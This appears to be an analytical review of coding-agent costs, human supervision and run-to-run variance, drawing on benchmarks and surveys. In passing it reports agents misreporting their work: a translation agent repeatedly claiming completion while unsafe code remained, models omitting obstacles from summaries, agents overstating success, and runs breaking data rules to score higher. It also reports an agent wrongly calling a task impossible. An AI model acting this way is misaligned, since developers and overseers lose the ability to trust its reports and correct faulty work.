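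Human judgements of difficulty are a poor guide to what a task will cost. SWE-bench Verified includes engineers' estimates of how long each task would take a person. Those estimates correlated with the tokens used at 0.32 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts of their token use were not much better, correlating with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model tended to guess too low.

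A cheap trial run can make the cost of a new task easier to predict. Smékal predicted a new task's cost at various settings from the costs of four other tasks, with a typical error of 161%. After one run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, the error fell to 36%.

### How much the instructions matter

How developers describe a task can also affect its cost. Smékal wrote 12 descriptions of each of the five tasks and ran each one 15 times at three levels of effort. The fullest description had eight sections, including a user story (a short account of who needs the change and why), examples of correct behaviour, edge cases and requirements.

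Cutting the task description down to a heading and the user story raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 13% to 115% depending on the task. Removing a single section usually made little difference to the cost, and often lowered it slightly. But without the worked examples, the agent took 7% more steps on average, and 20% more at low effort. Apart from giving the agent the solution, pasting in the raw output of the failing tests was the cheapest option at low effort for four of the five tasks.

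The effort setting mattered much more than the description. A typical run cost $0.12 at low effort and $0.56 at the highest.

Saving tokens is rarely a good enough reason to write a longer description. On a run that costs $0.56, a 30% saving is about 17 cents, or four seconds of a developer's time at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. Preventing failures would be a better reason, but Smékal's experiment could hardly detect that benefit because Kimi K3 already solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time. In the invoicing example, describing in the issue what should happen in May might have spared the maintainer a second review.

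### What current agents cost

All eight models in Bai and colleagues' study are now old. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives these figures for current agents from its November Coding Agent Index. The last column is the cost divided by the score, a rough cost per solved task.

| Agent | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
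|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity CLI | 59 | $6.86 | about $12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 | about $22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 | about $27 |

According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the index averages three benchmarks with 322 tasks in all, and each agent attempts every task three times. One benchmark asks questions about a codebase instead of requesting changes, and another gives working solutions between 70% and 100% of the credit, so the score only approximates the share of tasks solved. Artificial Analysis calculates costs from list prices for tokens and current measurements of how often each model's input comes from the cache. Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* notes that many developers have a subscription instead of paying per token, so their costs may be quite different.

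Token prices are a poor guide to what a task costs. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million fresh input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and cached input cost four times as much with Astra as with Fable. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the two models scored the same on the coding index and that Astra cost about 60% as much per task. Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent on the index.

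The harness also affects cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a study in which the cost per merged feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, with the model, the feature and the standard of review held constant. That is within the range Liu and Han found.

A newer model can cost more or less per task than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the cost per task on its general index fell from $1.99 with GPT-5.6 Sol to $1.05 with GPT-6 Sol and $0.72 with GPT-6.1 Sol, while the score rose by 5 points. But Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though its cache was cheaper, because it produced about 1.7 times as much output.

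A new model can also be an improvement because it is cheaper, even if it does not score higher. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no better than GPT-6 Astra on the coding index, but OpenAI charges 20% less for its output and uncached input, and 60% less for its cached input. A benchmark that reports only success would not show this improvement.

Such comparisons are valid only within one version of an index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists that model at $1.67 per task on an earlier version of the general index, and the September article lists it at $3.26, after the tasks had changed.

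### Adding the cost of checking

A developer usually has to look at an agent's work before using it, and a failed attempt takes time to check as well. Suppose each attempt costs *c* for the model and *h* for the person who checks it, and succeeds with probability *p*. If the developer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, she will need 1/*p* attempts on average, so

cost per solved task = (c + h) / p

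This can reverse the ranking of a cheap model and a strong one. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), it passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If an attempt with Opus costs 1 unit, the costs per solved task are

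Ergo: (0.1 + h) / 0.65

Opus 5.5: (1 + h) / 0.85

| Cost of checking one attempt | Ergo, per solved task | Opus 5.5, per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 2.35 |
| 2.825 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 7.85 | 7.06 |
| 10 | 15.54 | 12.94 |

If checking is free, Ergo is more than seven times cheaper than Opus. The two cost the same when checking an attempt costs about 2.8 times as much as running Opus. If checking costs more than that, Opus is cheaper because it wastes less of the reviewer's time.

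The break-even checking time depends on the size of the task. If a run with Opus costs $1, Opus is the better buy once checking costs more than $2.83, or a little over a minute at $150 an hour. If a run costs $12.61, the average for Opus 5.5 on the coding index, the break-even point is about $36, or 14 minutes. The stronger model therefore makes more sense for small tasks that a person must review, while the cheaper one is attractive where automated tests can do most of the checking.

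The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a model that has just failed a task is as likely to solve it on the next try. In practice, a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Suppose, at the other extreme, that Ergo always solves the same 65 tasks out of 100, and that Opus always solves those and 20 more. Retrying with the same model is then pointless, but a developer could give every task to Ergo first and pass the 35 failures to Opus. That would cost 45 + 135*h* for 85 solved tasks, compared with 100 + 100*h* for using Opus from the start. Opus alone becomes cheaper once *h* exceeds about 1.6, rather than 2.8 as in the simpler calculation.

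It also assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If she misses one wrong solution in ten, about 5% of the work she accepts from Ergo will be faulty, compared with under 2% from Opus. A fault that reaches customers can cost far more than either run, which would favour Opus even when checking is quick. Tests are cheaper than reviewers but miss more. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that had passed tests.

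Checking an agent's work often costs much more than running the model. In the invoicing example, agent A used $0.60 of tokens and 20 minutes of people's time, which is worth $50 at $150 an hour. With heavy use, the model can cost more than people's time. OpenAI said in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, twice the cost of eight hours of work at $150 an hour.

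### Comparing agents at different budgets

Many agents can do better if the user spends more, so a single score and a single cost may not show which agent is best. Tom Cunningham's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a note for METR (2026), surveys ways to compare agents whose performance changes with spending.

| | Tasks solved at $1 per task | Tasks solved at $10 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 50% | 60% |
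| Agent D | 30% | 80% |

C is ahead at $1 and D at $10. One of the metrics in the note resolves this by asking how much cash would be as good as having the agent. If *s*(*x*) is the agent's performance when the user spends *x*, and *U* is how well off the user is with a given performance and spending, the agent's value *v* satisfies

U(0, −v) = the largest value of U(s(x), x) over all budgets x

The left side describes someone who gets no work done but receives *v* in cash, and the right side describes someone who uses the agent at its best budget.

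Which agent is better depends on how much a solved task is worth to the user. If a solved task is worth $10, agent C is worth $4 per task, because with a budget of $1 it solves half the tasks, which gives an average of $5 minus the $1 budget. Agent D is worth $2 per task. If a solved task is worth $100, both agents do best with the larger budget, and C is worth $50 per task while D is worth $70.

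Effort settings let users choose between lower cost and better performance. Fable 5.1 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' general index at its second-highest setting, for $2.72 per task, and 66 at its highest, for $3.76. If one point meant one more task solved in every hundred, the highest setting would cost an extra $104 for each additional task solved, and would be worth using only if solving a task was worth more than that.

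METR's note also discusses metrics based on human effort. If we know that an agent can do tasks that take a person two hours, we might be able to predict how it will perform on a new task without testing it, provided that the figure is stable across kinds of tasks. But Bai and colleagues found a weak correlation between how difficult a task is for humans and how many tokens an agent uses on it, which suggests that such a figure would not predict cost very well.

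The note suggests measuring both people and agents in money so that they can be compared on the same scale. METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agent is the better buy below that budget and the person is above it. For example, an agent might find the easy improvements to a program for $50 and then get stuck, while an engineer keeps making progress as spending increases. The first results come from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder describes them as underwhelming, though the newest models may do better.

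### Token spending across a company

Some companies treat engineers' token bills as a sign of productivity. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that a Meta employee built a dashboard where colleagues competed to use the most tokens, and that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets. To find out what the bills measure, the researchers compared token use with commits for 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, over five weeks of summer 2026.

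In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. This compares different weeks for the same engineer, as Heilman and colleagues' model of Copilot use does. Engineers choose when to use agents, so the result does not mean that doubling someone's budget would raise their output by 10%. Commits are also a rough measure of a week's work, which tends to make the relationship look weaker than it is.

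Most of the variation in spending was between people. Over the five weeks, an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. Even among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of spending was 39 to 240 times the 10th. The available data on people's work, including their role, team, commits and lines changed, explained 38% of the variation between engineers and 13% of the variation from week to week. The 178 engineers who did not use the metered agents had made more commits in the preceding weeks than those who did (a median of 65 compared with 52), though this difference could be due to chance.

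Up to about two fifths of the spending did not vary with output. Some of it may have been waste, but agents also do work that never becomes a commit. In a separate company survey, technical staff said in 89% of their assessments of an agent that they had used it that week for something other than writing code, such as analysis or planning. The token records do not show what each request was for, so the researchers could not separate useful research from an agent repeating steps without making progress.

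Some companies that sell productivity reports divide an engineer's token bill by the number of pull requests merged. This is a problem when an engineer spends a week using an agent to investigate a design and rightly decides not to build it, because the bill would be large and there would be no merged pull requests to divide it by. The researchers recommend using token spending for accounting at most, and judging the work by its tasks and outcomes.

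## How much human supervision agents need

Whether Ergo or Opus 5.5 is the better buy depends on how long a person takes to check each attempt, but few studies measure that time directly. Most count recorded events instead, such as corrections typed to the agent or lines of code the developer deleted.

In the invoicing example, agent A needed one correction and 20 minutes of people's time. Each measure of supervision would record that correction differently, and none would capture it fully.

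| Measure | Agent A's fix | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective messages | 1 | Checking that finds nothing to correct |
| Interruptions | 0 | Corrections sent after the agent has stopped |
| Human minutes | 20 | Which task the minutes belong to, if several agents are running |
| Review time | Part of the 20 minutes | Writing instructions, and repairs found necessary later |
| Agent's code kept | Most of it | Whether anyone read the code before keeping it |
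| Work fully handed over | Does not count | How much help the rest of the work needed |

The hardest part of supervision to observe is the checking developers do without typing anything. A developer who reads 300 lines, finds no problems and merges them leaves the same record as one who merges them unread. Becker and colleagues had to label screen recordings to measure how long people spent reviewing AI output. Deng's estimate from transcripts counted only the periods in which someone typed a message.

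Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on coding agents has neglected human supervision. They propose measuring how often a person judges an agent's output correctly. An agent that writes short, clear changes could do well on this measure even if it solves fewer tasks. In their comparison on SWE-bench Verified, agents' changes were consistently longer than the human fixes, which gives a reviewer more to read.

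### Corrections and interruptions in real sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The September version covers more than 700 public repositories and 229,000 user messages. The developers volunteered by installing Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting commits.

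A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. In sessions with Claude Code, which make up about 69% of the data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in some other way in 45.7%. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file (a project's introductory document), but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

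Pushback includes corrections, rejections such as "undo that", and reports that the result does not work. Users pushed back at about the same rate whether the agent or the person wrote most of the code. Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns, so users usually had to notice misunderstandings themselves.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of all its actions. These users were changing course before the agent had written any code, when a change takes little work.

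The logs record interruptions directly, but the figure for other pushback depends on an AI judge. Baumann and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, classify each user message as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these, based on the message and the conversation before it. Two people also labeled 100 messages. The model's labels matched their final labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback, and 67% of the time on the exact category. A larger model, GPT-5.4, reached 83% and 74% but cost much more to run.

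If the judge mislabels 21% of messages and every mistake goes the same way, the true rate of pushback could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 67%. Mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the true rate is probably closer to the measured 45.7% than those extremes suggest. Baumann and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from the judge's labels.

The judge's definition of a correction is also broad, and includes users changing their minds about what they want, for example by deciding to skip the tests after all. So although users complained about or interrupted half of all turns, the agent was not necessarily at fault in all of them.

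The volunteers may also be unusual, since people who install a new tool to record their AI sessions are early adopters. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and none come from companies' private code. Agents might need more help with private code if it is old and undocumented, or less if it is well organised.

### Code that people throw away

Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code people kept. They replayed each agent's edits in order, marked every line it had written, and checked which lines were in the final commit. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% was committed. People deleted about 30% before committing, and the agents rewrote most of the rest.

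A deleted line may still have been useful if the developer moved or rewrote it. To see how often this happened, the researchers examined 100 deletions by hand. In 92 of them, the code did not reappear in the commit at all.

The larger problem is that Entire saves a session only when the developer commits something, so a session never enters the data if the developer discards everything the agent did. If a fifth of all agent code were in such sessions, the survival rate would be 47.5% instead of 59.4%. The 59.4% figure also covers only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to committed code.

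In the April version of the data, only 44.3% of agent code survived. Better models may explain some of the rise since then, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

### Cost and working style

Baumann and colleagues sorted the sessions by who wrote the committed code. They call a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. The costs and times in the table are medians. The last column counts new warnings from Semgrep, a program that scans code for likely security faults.

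| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Model cost per 100 lines | Minutes per 100 lines | Agent's code surviving | Security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 25.0% | $1.33 | 7.6 | – | 0.12 |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | $0.92 | 5.5 | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent (vibe coding) | 41.1% | $2.71 | 10.7 | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues divide the cost of the model by all committed lines, including those the person wrote. By this measure, work shared between developer and agent looks by far the cheapest, and they suggest that the push towards full autonomy may be counterproductive. But a developer who writes half the code by hand halves the agent's apparent cost per line, and the measure leaves out her time outside the session.

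A rough correction removes much of the difference. Agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines on average. If that is an average over sessions, they wrote about 42% of the lines in shared sessions, so the cost was about $2.20 per 100 agent-written lines, which is still less than $2.71.

The survival rates are also ambiguous. People kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, perhaps because it suited the task better or because they checked it less. Vibe-coded commits introduced nearly four times as many security warnings per line as commits written by people, which fits the second explanation. However, a third of all the warnings concerned one habit in configuring automated builds, and people may also use different styles for different kinds of project.

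### A benchmark with a simulated user

People who use different models in SWE-chat also do different work. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared models on the same work by turning recorded sessions into tasks that any agent can attempt. They started with 11,260 sessions, 5,851 of them from SWE-chat, and kept 109 that had a recoverable copy of the code, a clear goal and a checkable outcome.

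The agent receives the original user's first request. After each of the agent's turns, another model playing the user reads a summary of what the agent has done. This simulated user has notes on what the original user wanted and what prompted each of their later messages. It can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or stay silent. At the end, a judging model scores the code against a fixed list of goals, and a score of at least 0.85 counts as success.

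Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which user was real. The four people picked the simulated user 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5 to 51.6), so they could not reliably tell the two apart.

The benchmark measures steering with a weighted count:

user correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

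A correction says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, while a nudge only implies doubt. One correction and two nudges add up to 1.4. New requirements, neutral questions and approval add nothing to the total.

In the invoicing example, telling the agent that customers will never return to the 31st would count as 1. Asking "Are you sure about May?" would count as 0.2, even though the maintainer would have needed the same reading and thinking to find the fault. The formula measures how forcefully the user objects more than how much work went into the objection.

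Seven models attempted every task twice in the OpenCode harness.

| Model | Tasks solved (pass@1) | User correction per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 74,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 29,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 42,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 41,700 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 41,600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 49,800 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 43,400 |

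A perfect score is not a realistic target. The original developers' changes passed only about 78% of the time, partly because some of the goals, such as explaining the change to the user, cannot be judged from finished code.

### Whether stronger models need less steering

Across the seven models, the correlation between success and user correction was −0.92, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Wu and colleagues conclude that more capable agents need less intervention.

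With only seven models, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the correlation from about −0.54 to −0.99. Much of the relationship comes from the models at the two ends. The four in the middle have values between 1.53 and 1.59, and the two of them that solved more tasks needed slightly more correction than the other two. Without MiniMax-2.7, the correlation is −0.81.

The design also makes this result more likely. The simulated user corrects the agent when its work falls short, so an agent that fails more often will usually receive more corrections, and success and correction partly measure the same mistakes. The relationship is still informative because corrections gave weaker agents a chance to catch up, yet those agents still succeeded less often.

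Wu and colleagues set out to test whether a stronger model needs less help to reach the same level of performance, but the weaker models solved fewer tasks even with more corrections. A direct test would compare how many corrections each model needed on tasks that both eventually solved, or continue correcting the weaker model until it succeeded.

The simulated user cannot interrupt, so an agent that spends 20 minutes on the wrong approach before ending its turn receives one correction, the same number as an agent that makes that mistake in one minute. A model that works longer without stopping could therefore appear to need less steering while wasting more of the user's time.

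The gains from one generation to the next are modest. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, the success rate rose from 58% to 63%, and user corrections fell from 1.59 to 1.38 per task (13%). If each correction takes five minutes, that saves about one minute per task. The newer model also wrote 76% more output tokens. GLM-5.2's success rate was 3 points higher than GLM-5.1's, with nearly the same amount of correction.

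Even the rise in success between the two Opus models could be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 9 points, calculated with the same formula as for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro.

Steering has not clearly declined in ordinary use. Baumann and colleagues found that the rates of interruption and pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while Anthropic released several stronger models. Developers may have given those models harder work, and many new people joined the sample. The two studies are compatible because a stronger model can need less correction on the same task while its user corrects it as often as before on more ambitious tasks.

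### Twenty-nine interventions in six translations

Human interventions are easier to count when the software itself triggers them. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) describe Reboot, a system they built to translate interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. They used it on six interpreters, each with 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C. Every agent in the system was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

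Reboot first strips an interpreter down to a minimal version, translates that, and then restores the missing features a few at a time. One agent writes the code, another runs the tests and looks for cheating, and a third reviews the code. A manager agent reads their reports and decides what to do next. It calls in a person when an agent reports that its task is impossible, or when repeated attempts (typically 5 to 10 rounds) make no progress.

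| Program | Lines of C | Interventions | Hours running | Model cost | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 1 | 36.0 | $714 | 79% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 1 | 27.7 | $463 | 79% |
| picoc | 8,486 | 4 | 46.2 | $971 | 70% |
| wren | 8,325 | 8 | 46.2 | $950 | 92% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 4 | 44.8 | $958 | 75% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 11 | 90.5 | $1,782 | 62% |

The 29 interventions took about five minutes each, or just under two and a half hours in total. The agents ran for 291 hours, so they needed a person about once every ten hours. During the translation of picoc, for example, an agent claimed it could not remove the remaining unsafe code, which bypasses Rust's memory protections. The person overruled it and suggested another approach. The same agent later kept reporting that it had finished while unsafe code remained, and the manager called the person again.

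Two and a half hours is very little supervision for six working translations, but it leaves out several kinds of human work. The researchers did not count four minor rescues that took only seconds, such as restarting a frozen agent. They had also built the system, writing about 6,000 lines of Python and 30 instruction files, and added tests for programs that had too few. A researcher handled the interventions, and someone who knew the system less well might have needed longer than five minutes.

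The largest omission is the time spent checking the result. All six translations passed every test that Reboot had access to, but they failed between 8% and 38% of separate tests that the agents never saw. One of the researchers spent 10 to 20 hours per program preparing these hidden tests, or 60 to 120 hours in total, which is roughly 25 to 50 times as long as the interventions took.

The researchers wrote the hidden tests to evaluate their method. Someone using Reboot could skip writing such tests, but would then have no way of knowing that pocketpy still failed more than a third of them. The number of interventions was also a poor guide to the quality of the result, since wren needed eight and passed the most hidden tests, while awk needed one and passed 79%.

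### How much work people hand over completely

Researchers can also ask people how much of their work needs no supervision, as Anthropic (2025) did in the staff survey that Hua cited. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Someone with average use who could delegate the full 20% would still need to supervise about two thirds of the work they did with Claude.

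Some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to include tasks that needed a quick look, and others only tasks that needed no checking. The answer bands were probably also wide. For a similar question about the year ahead, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered five bands, the lowest being 0–20%, so people who expected to hand over nothing gave the same answer as those who expected to hand over a fifth of their work.

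In interviews, Anthropic's staff said they kept most design decisions for themselves. Checking the work they delegated could still take considerable expertise. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and someone with less experience might have missed the problem.

In company logs, the number of actions Claude Code took between human inputs rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. This could mean that people steered the agent half as much for the same work, or that the agent took more steps to do it. The logs also do not record how long people spent reading the results.

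Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could handle. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 33% said 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and 4% said their entire job. These figures support the headline only if nearly everyone in the 30 to 60% group meant at least half. The survey covers all kinds of users, not just developers, and people may still need to check the work that AI can handle.

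### Relying on the agent's own report

Supervision would take much less time if developers could read an agent's summary of its work and examine only the tasks where the agent reported a problem. This would be safe only if the agent reported the problems it had identified.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company's latest models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, in two of its tests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that they otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended.

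Such omissions can hide faulty results from developers. Suppose an agent runs into obstacles in 10 of 100 tasks, each leading to a faulty result, and mentions 8 of them. A developer who checks only those 8 will miss 2 faulty results. If a newer model runs into the same 10 obstacles but mentions only 6, she will miss 4, and the newer model will seem more dependable to her because it reports fewer problems.

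Two tests do not show how often these omissions happen in ordinary work, and OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex substantially reduced them. Some evidence comes from real sessions with a mix of agents. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The rate is low, but a developer cannot tell from the agents' summaries which sessions those are.

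Tests written by the agent do not fully solve the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that when the same AI writes both the code and its tests, a developer has to check whether the tests capture what she wanted.

Separate agents can catch some false reports. Reboot's testing and reviewing agents rejected several claims that work was finished, which is one reason it needed a person so seldom. But these agents also approved translations that failed many of the hidden tests. Tests that a developer writes before the agent starts give her more independent evidence, though writing them takes time that a count of corrections does not include.

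## How results vary between tasks, developers and repeated runs

Developers could spend much less time checking an agent's work if they knew which tasks it would fail, but an average success rate is little help in predicting this. Some tasks are harder than others, some developers gain more from AI than others, and the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Whether a team should run the agent again, give it different work, or ignore the average depends on which of these differences matters most.

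### Splitting one success rate into tasks and runs

Wu and colleagues ran each model twice on every task in SWE-Together, the benchmark with a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of tasks on an average run, but 52% on both runs. These two figures are enough to separate variation between tasks from variation between runs.

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. For scores like these, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) depends only on the success rate:

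total variance = 0.63 × (1 − 0.63) = 0.233

Now suppose each task has its own chance of success, *q*, which is the share of runs the agent would get right if it tried that task many times. The average of *q* over all tasks is 0.63. The chance of solving a task on two separate runs is *q*², so the average of *q*² is 0.52. The variance of *q* is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

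variance between tasks = 0.52 − 0.63² = 0.123

The rest is variation between runs of the same task:

variance between runs = 0.233 − 0.123 = 0.110

A little over half of the variation comes from which task the agent gets, and the rest comes from chance differences between runs. Opus would have solved 40% of the tasks twice if they had all been equally hard, and 63% if it had always solved the same ones.

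The split is approximate. The two runs disagreed on about 24 of the 109 tasks, and with so few tasks the variance between runs could plausibly be from 0.07 to 0.15. Some of this variance may come from the simulated user and the judging model, which can vary between runs as well as the agent.

### Whether to retry or move on

In the same results, Opus fails 37% of the time, and in 11% of cases it fails on the first run and succeeds on the second. A retry after a failure therefore succeeds about 30% of the time (0.11 / 0.37), compared with 63% for a first attempt at a new task from the same benchmark.

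A developer with a long list of equally valuable tasks should therefore move on after a failure. If she needs the failed task done, a retry makes sense when running and checking it costs less than about 30% of what the solution is worth to her. A third attempt is less likely to succeed than the second, because tasks that have failed twice are more often ones the agent can hardly ever solve. At that point she would probably do better to rewrite the instructions, try a stronger model or do the work herself.

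A second attempt raises the share of tasks solved at least once from 63% to 74%. If attempts were independent, as the simple formula for cost per solved task assumes, the share would be 86%.

Retrying helps some models more than others. After a failure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would succeed on a second attempt about 37% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 24%, although GPT-5.5 is the stronger model. A new version of a model can also be more consistent than the last without solving many more tasks on average. GLM-5.2's success rate was 3 percentage points higher than GLM-5.1's, but the share of tasks it solved twice was 7 points higher. With 109 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

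Retrying also helps only if someone can recognise the better result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each program on flights the agents never saw. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program than a single attempt.

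However, they removed rule-breaking attempts before choosing. Ten of the 312 runs had broken the task's data rules, for example by training on the evaluation data, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. A team that kept the top-scoring program would have tended to pick one that broke the rules.

### How many runs it takes to compare agents

Three attempts were enough to get a better program but far too few to rank the agents. Each program's score was the chance that it would rate a delayed flight as riskier than a punctual one. Scores typically varied by 0.0107 between runs of the same combination, while the averages for the six combinations were spread over 0.0095. In a separate comparison, a larger model scored clearly higher on average, but the smaller one still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that establishing the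 differences they saw would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

Averaging over many tasks removes much of the luck from an agent's benchmark score, but not all of it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the agent. Setting the model's temperature (which controls how randomly it chooses words) to zero did not eliminate the variation.

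In one pair of runs at zero temperature, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. The models they tested were much weaker than current ones. If an agent solves nearly every task, its score can't vary as much between runs, so fewer runs may be enough.

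More runs only make the score more precise for the tasks in the benchmark. A buyer wants to know about other tasks, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much reruns help with that:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

For Opus 4.8 on SWE-Together, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with one run per task and 4.0 with two. Even with unlimited runs it would be 3.4, because the benchmark has only 109 tasks. Adding tasks reduces both the variance from differences between tasks and the variance from differences between runs. In one of Miller's examples, reliably detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions, even with no variation between runs.

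Some benchmarks now warn against ranking models on small differences in score. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on 32 web applications, repeats its runs of the Anthropic and OpenAI models three times. It cautions that the reported variation does not include variation from the choice of applications, and that a gap as small as the one between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 does not establish a ranking.

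### The developer with the largest gain

Results also vary between developers. The pseudonymous blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data from METR's second trial, in which 57 developers did some tasks with AI and some without.

| Group | Estimated time saved with AI |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 6% |
| Tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour | 12% |
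| Other tasks | 5% |
| Developer with the highest estimate | 25% |

The gap between 12% and 5% is only weak evidence that developers can pick out tasks where AI helps more. TFD uses a one-hour threshold, chosen after some experimenting and partly because higher thresholds gave larger differences, and reports no confidence intervals. AI can save an hour only on a task that would take more than an hour without it, so the comparison is partly between long tasks and short ones.

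The 25% may be an overestimate, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose AI saves all 57 developers exactly 7%, and each person's estimate has a standard error of 20 percentage points. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.3 standard errors above the true value, or about 53%. The developer with that estimate would look like an expert user of AI despite benefiting no more than anyone else. The actual standard errors were probably larger than 20 points, since the developers averaged only about 14 tasks each.

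Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend partial pooling, which moves each estimate towards the overall average. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves:

pooled estimate = average + w × (own estimate − average)

w = true variance between developers / (true variance between developers + squared standard error)

If developers' true savings have a standard deviation of 10 points, then w is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. The estimate of 53% becomes 7 + 0.2 × 46, or about 16%. If the same developer had done four times as many tasks, the standard error would be 10 points, w would be 0.5, and the pooled estimate would be 30%. The method still counts an unusual result, but gives it more weight when it is based on more data.

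TFD's 25% comes from a statistical model that already pools results across developers, so it isn't simply the luckiest of 57 raw results. It is still uncertain, because the amount of pooling depends on how much developers really differ, which is hard to estimate from so few tasks each. Pooling also can't account for developers who refused to take part. TFD made a rough adjustment for missing developers and tasks, using assumptions chosen to favour AI, and got a saving of 20%.

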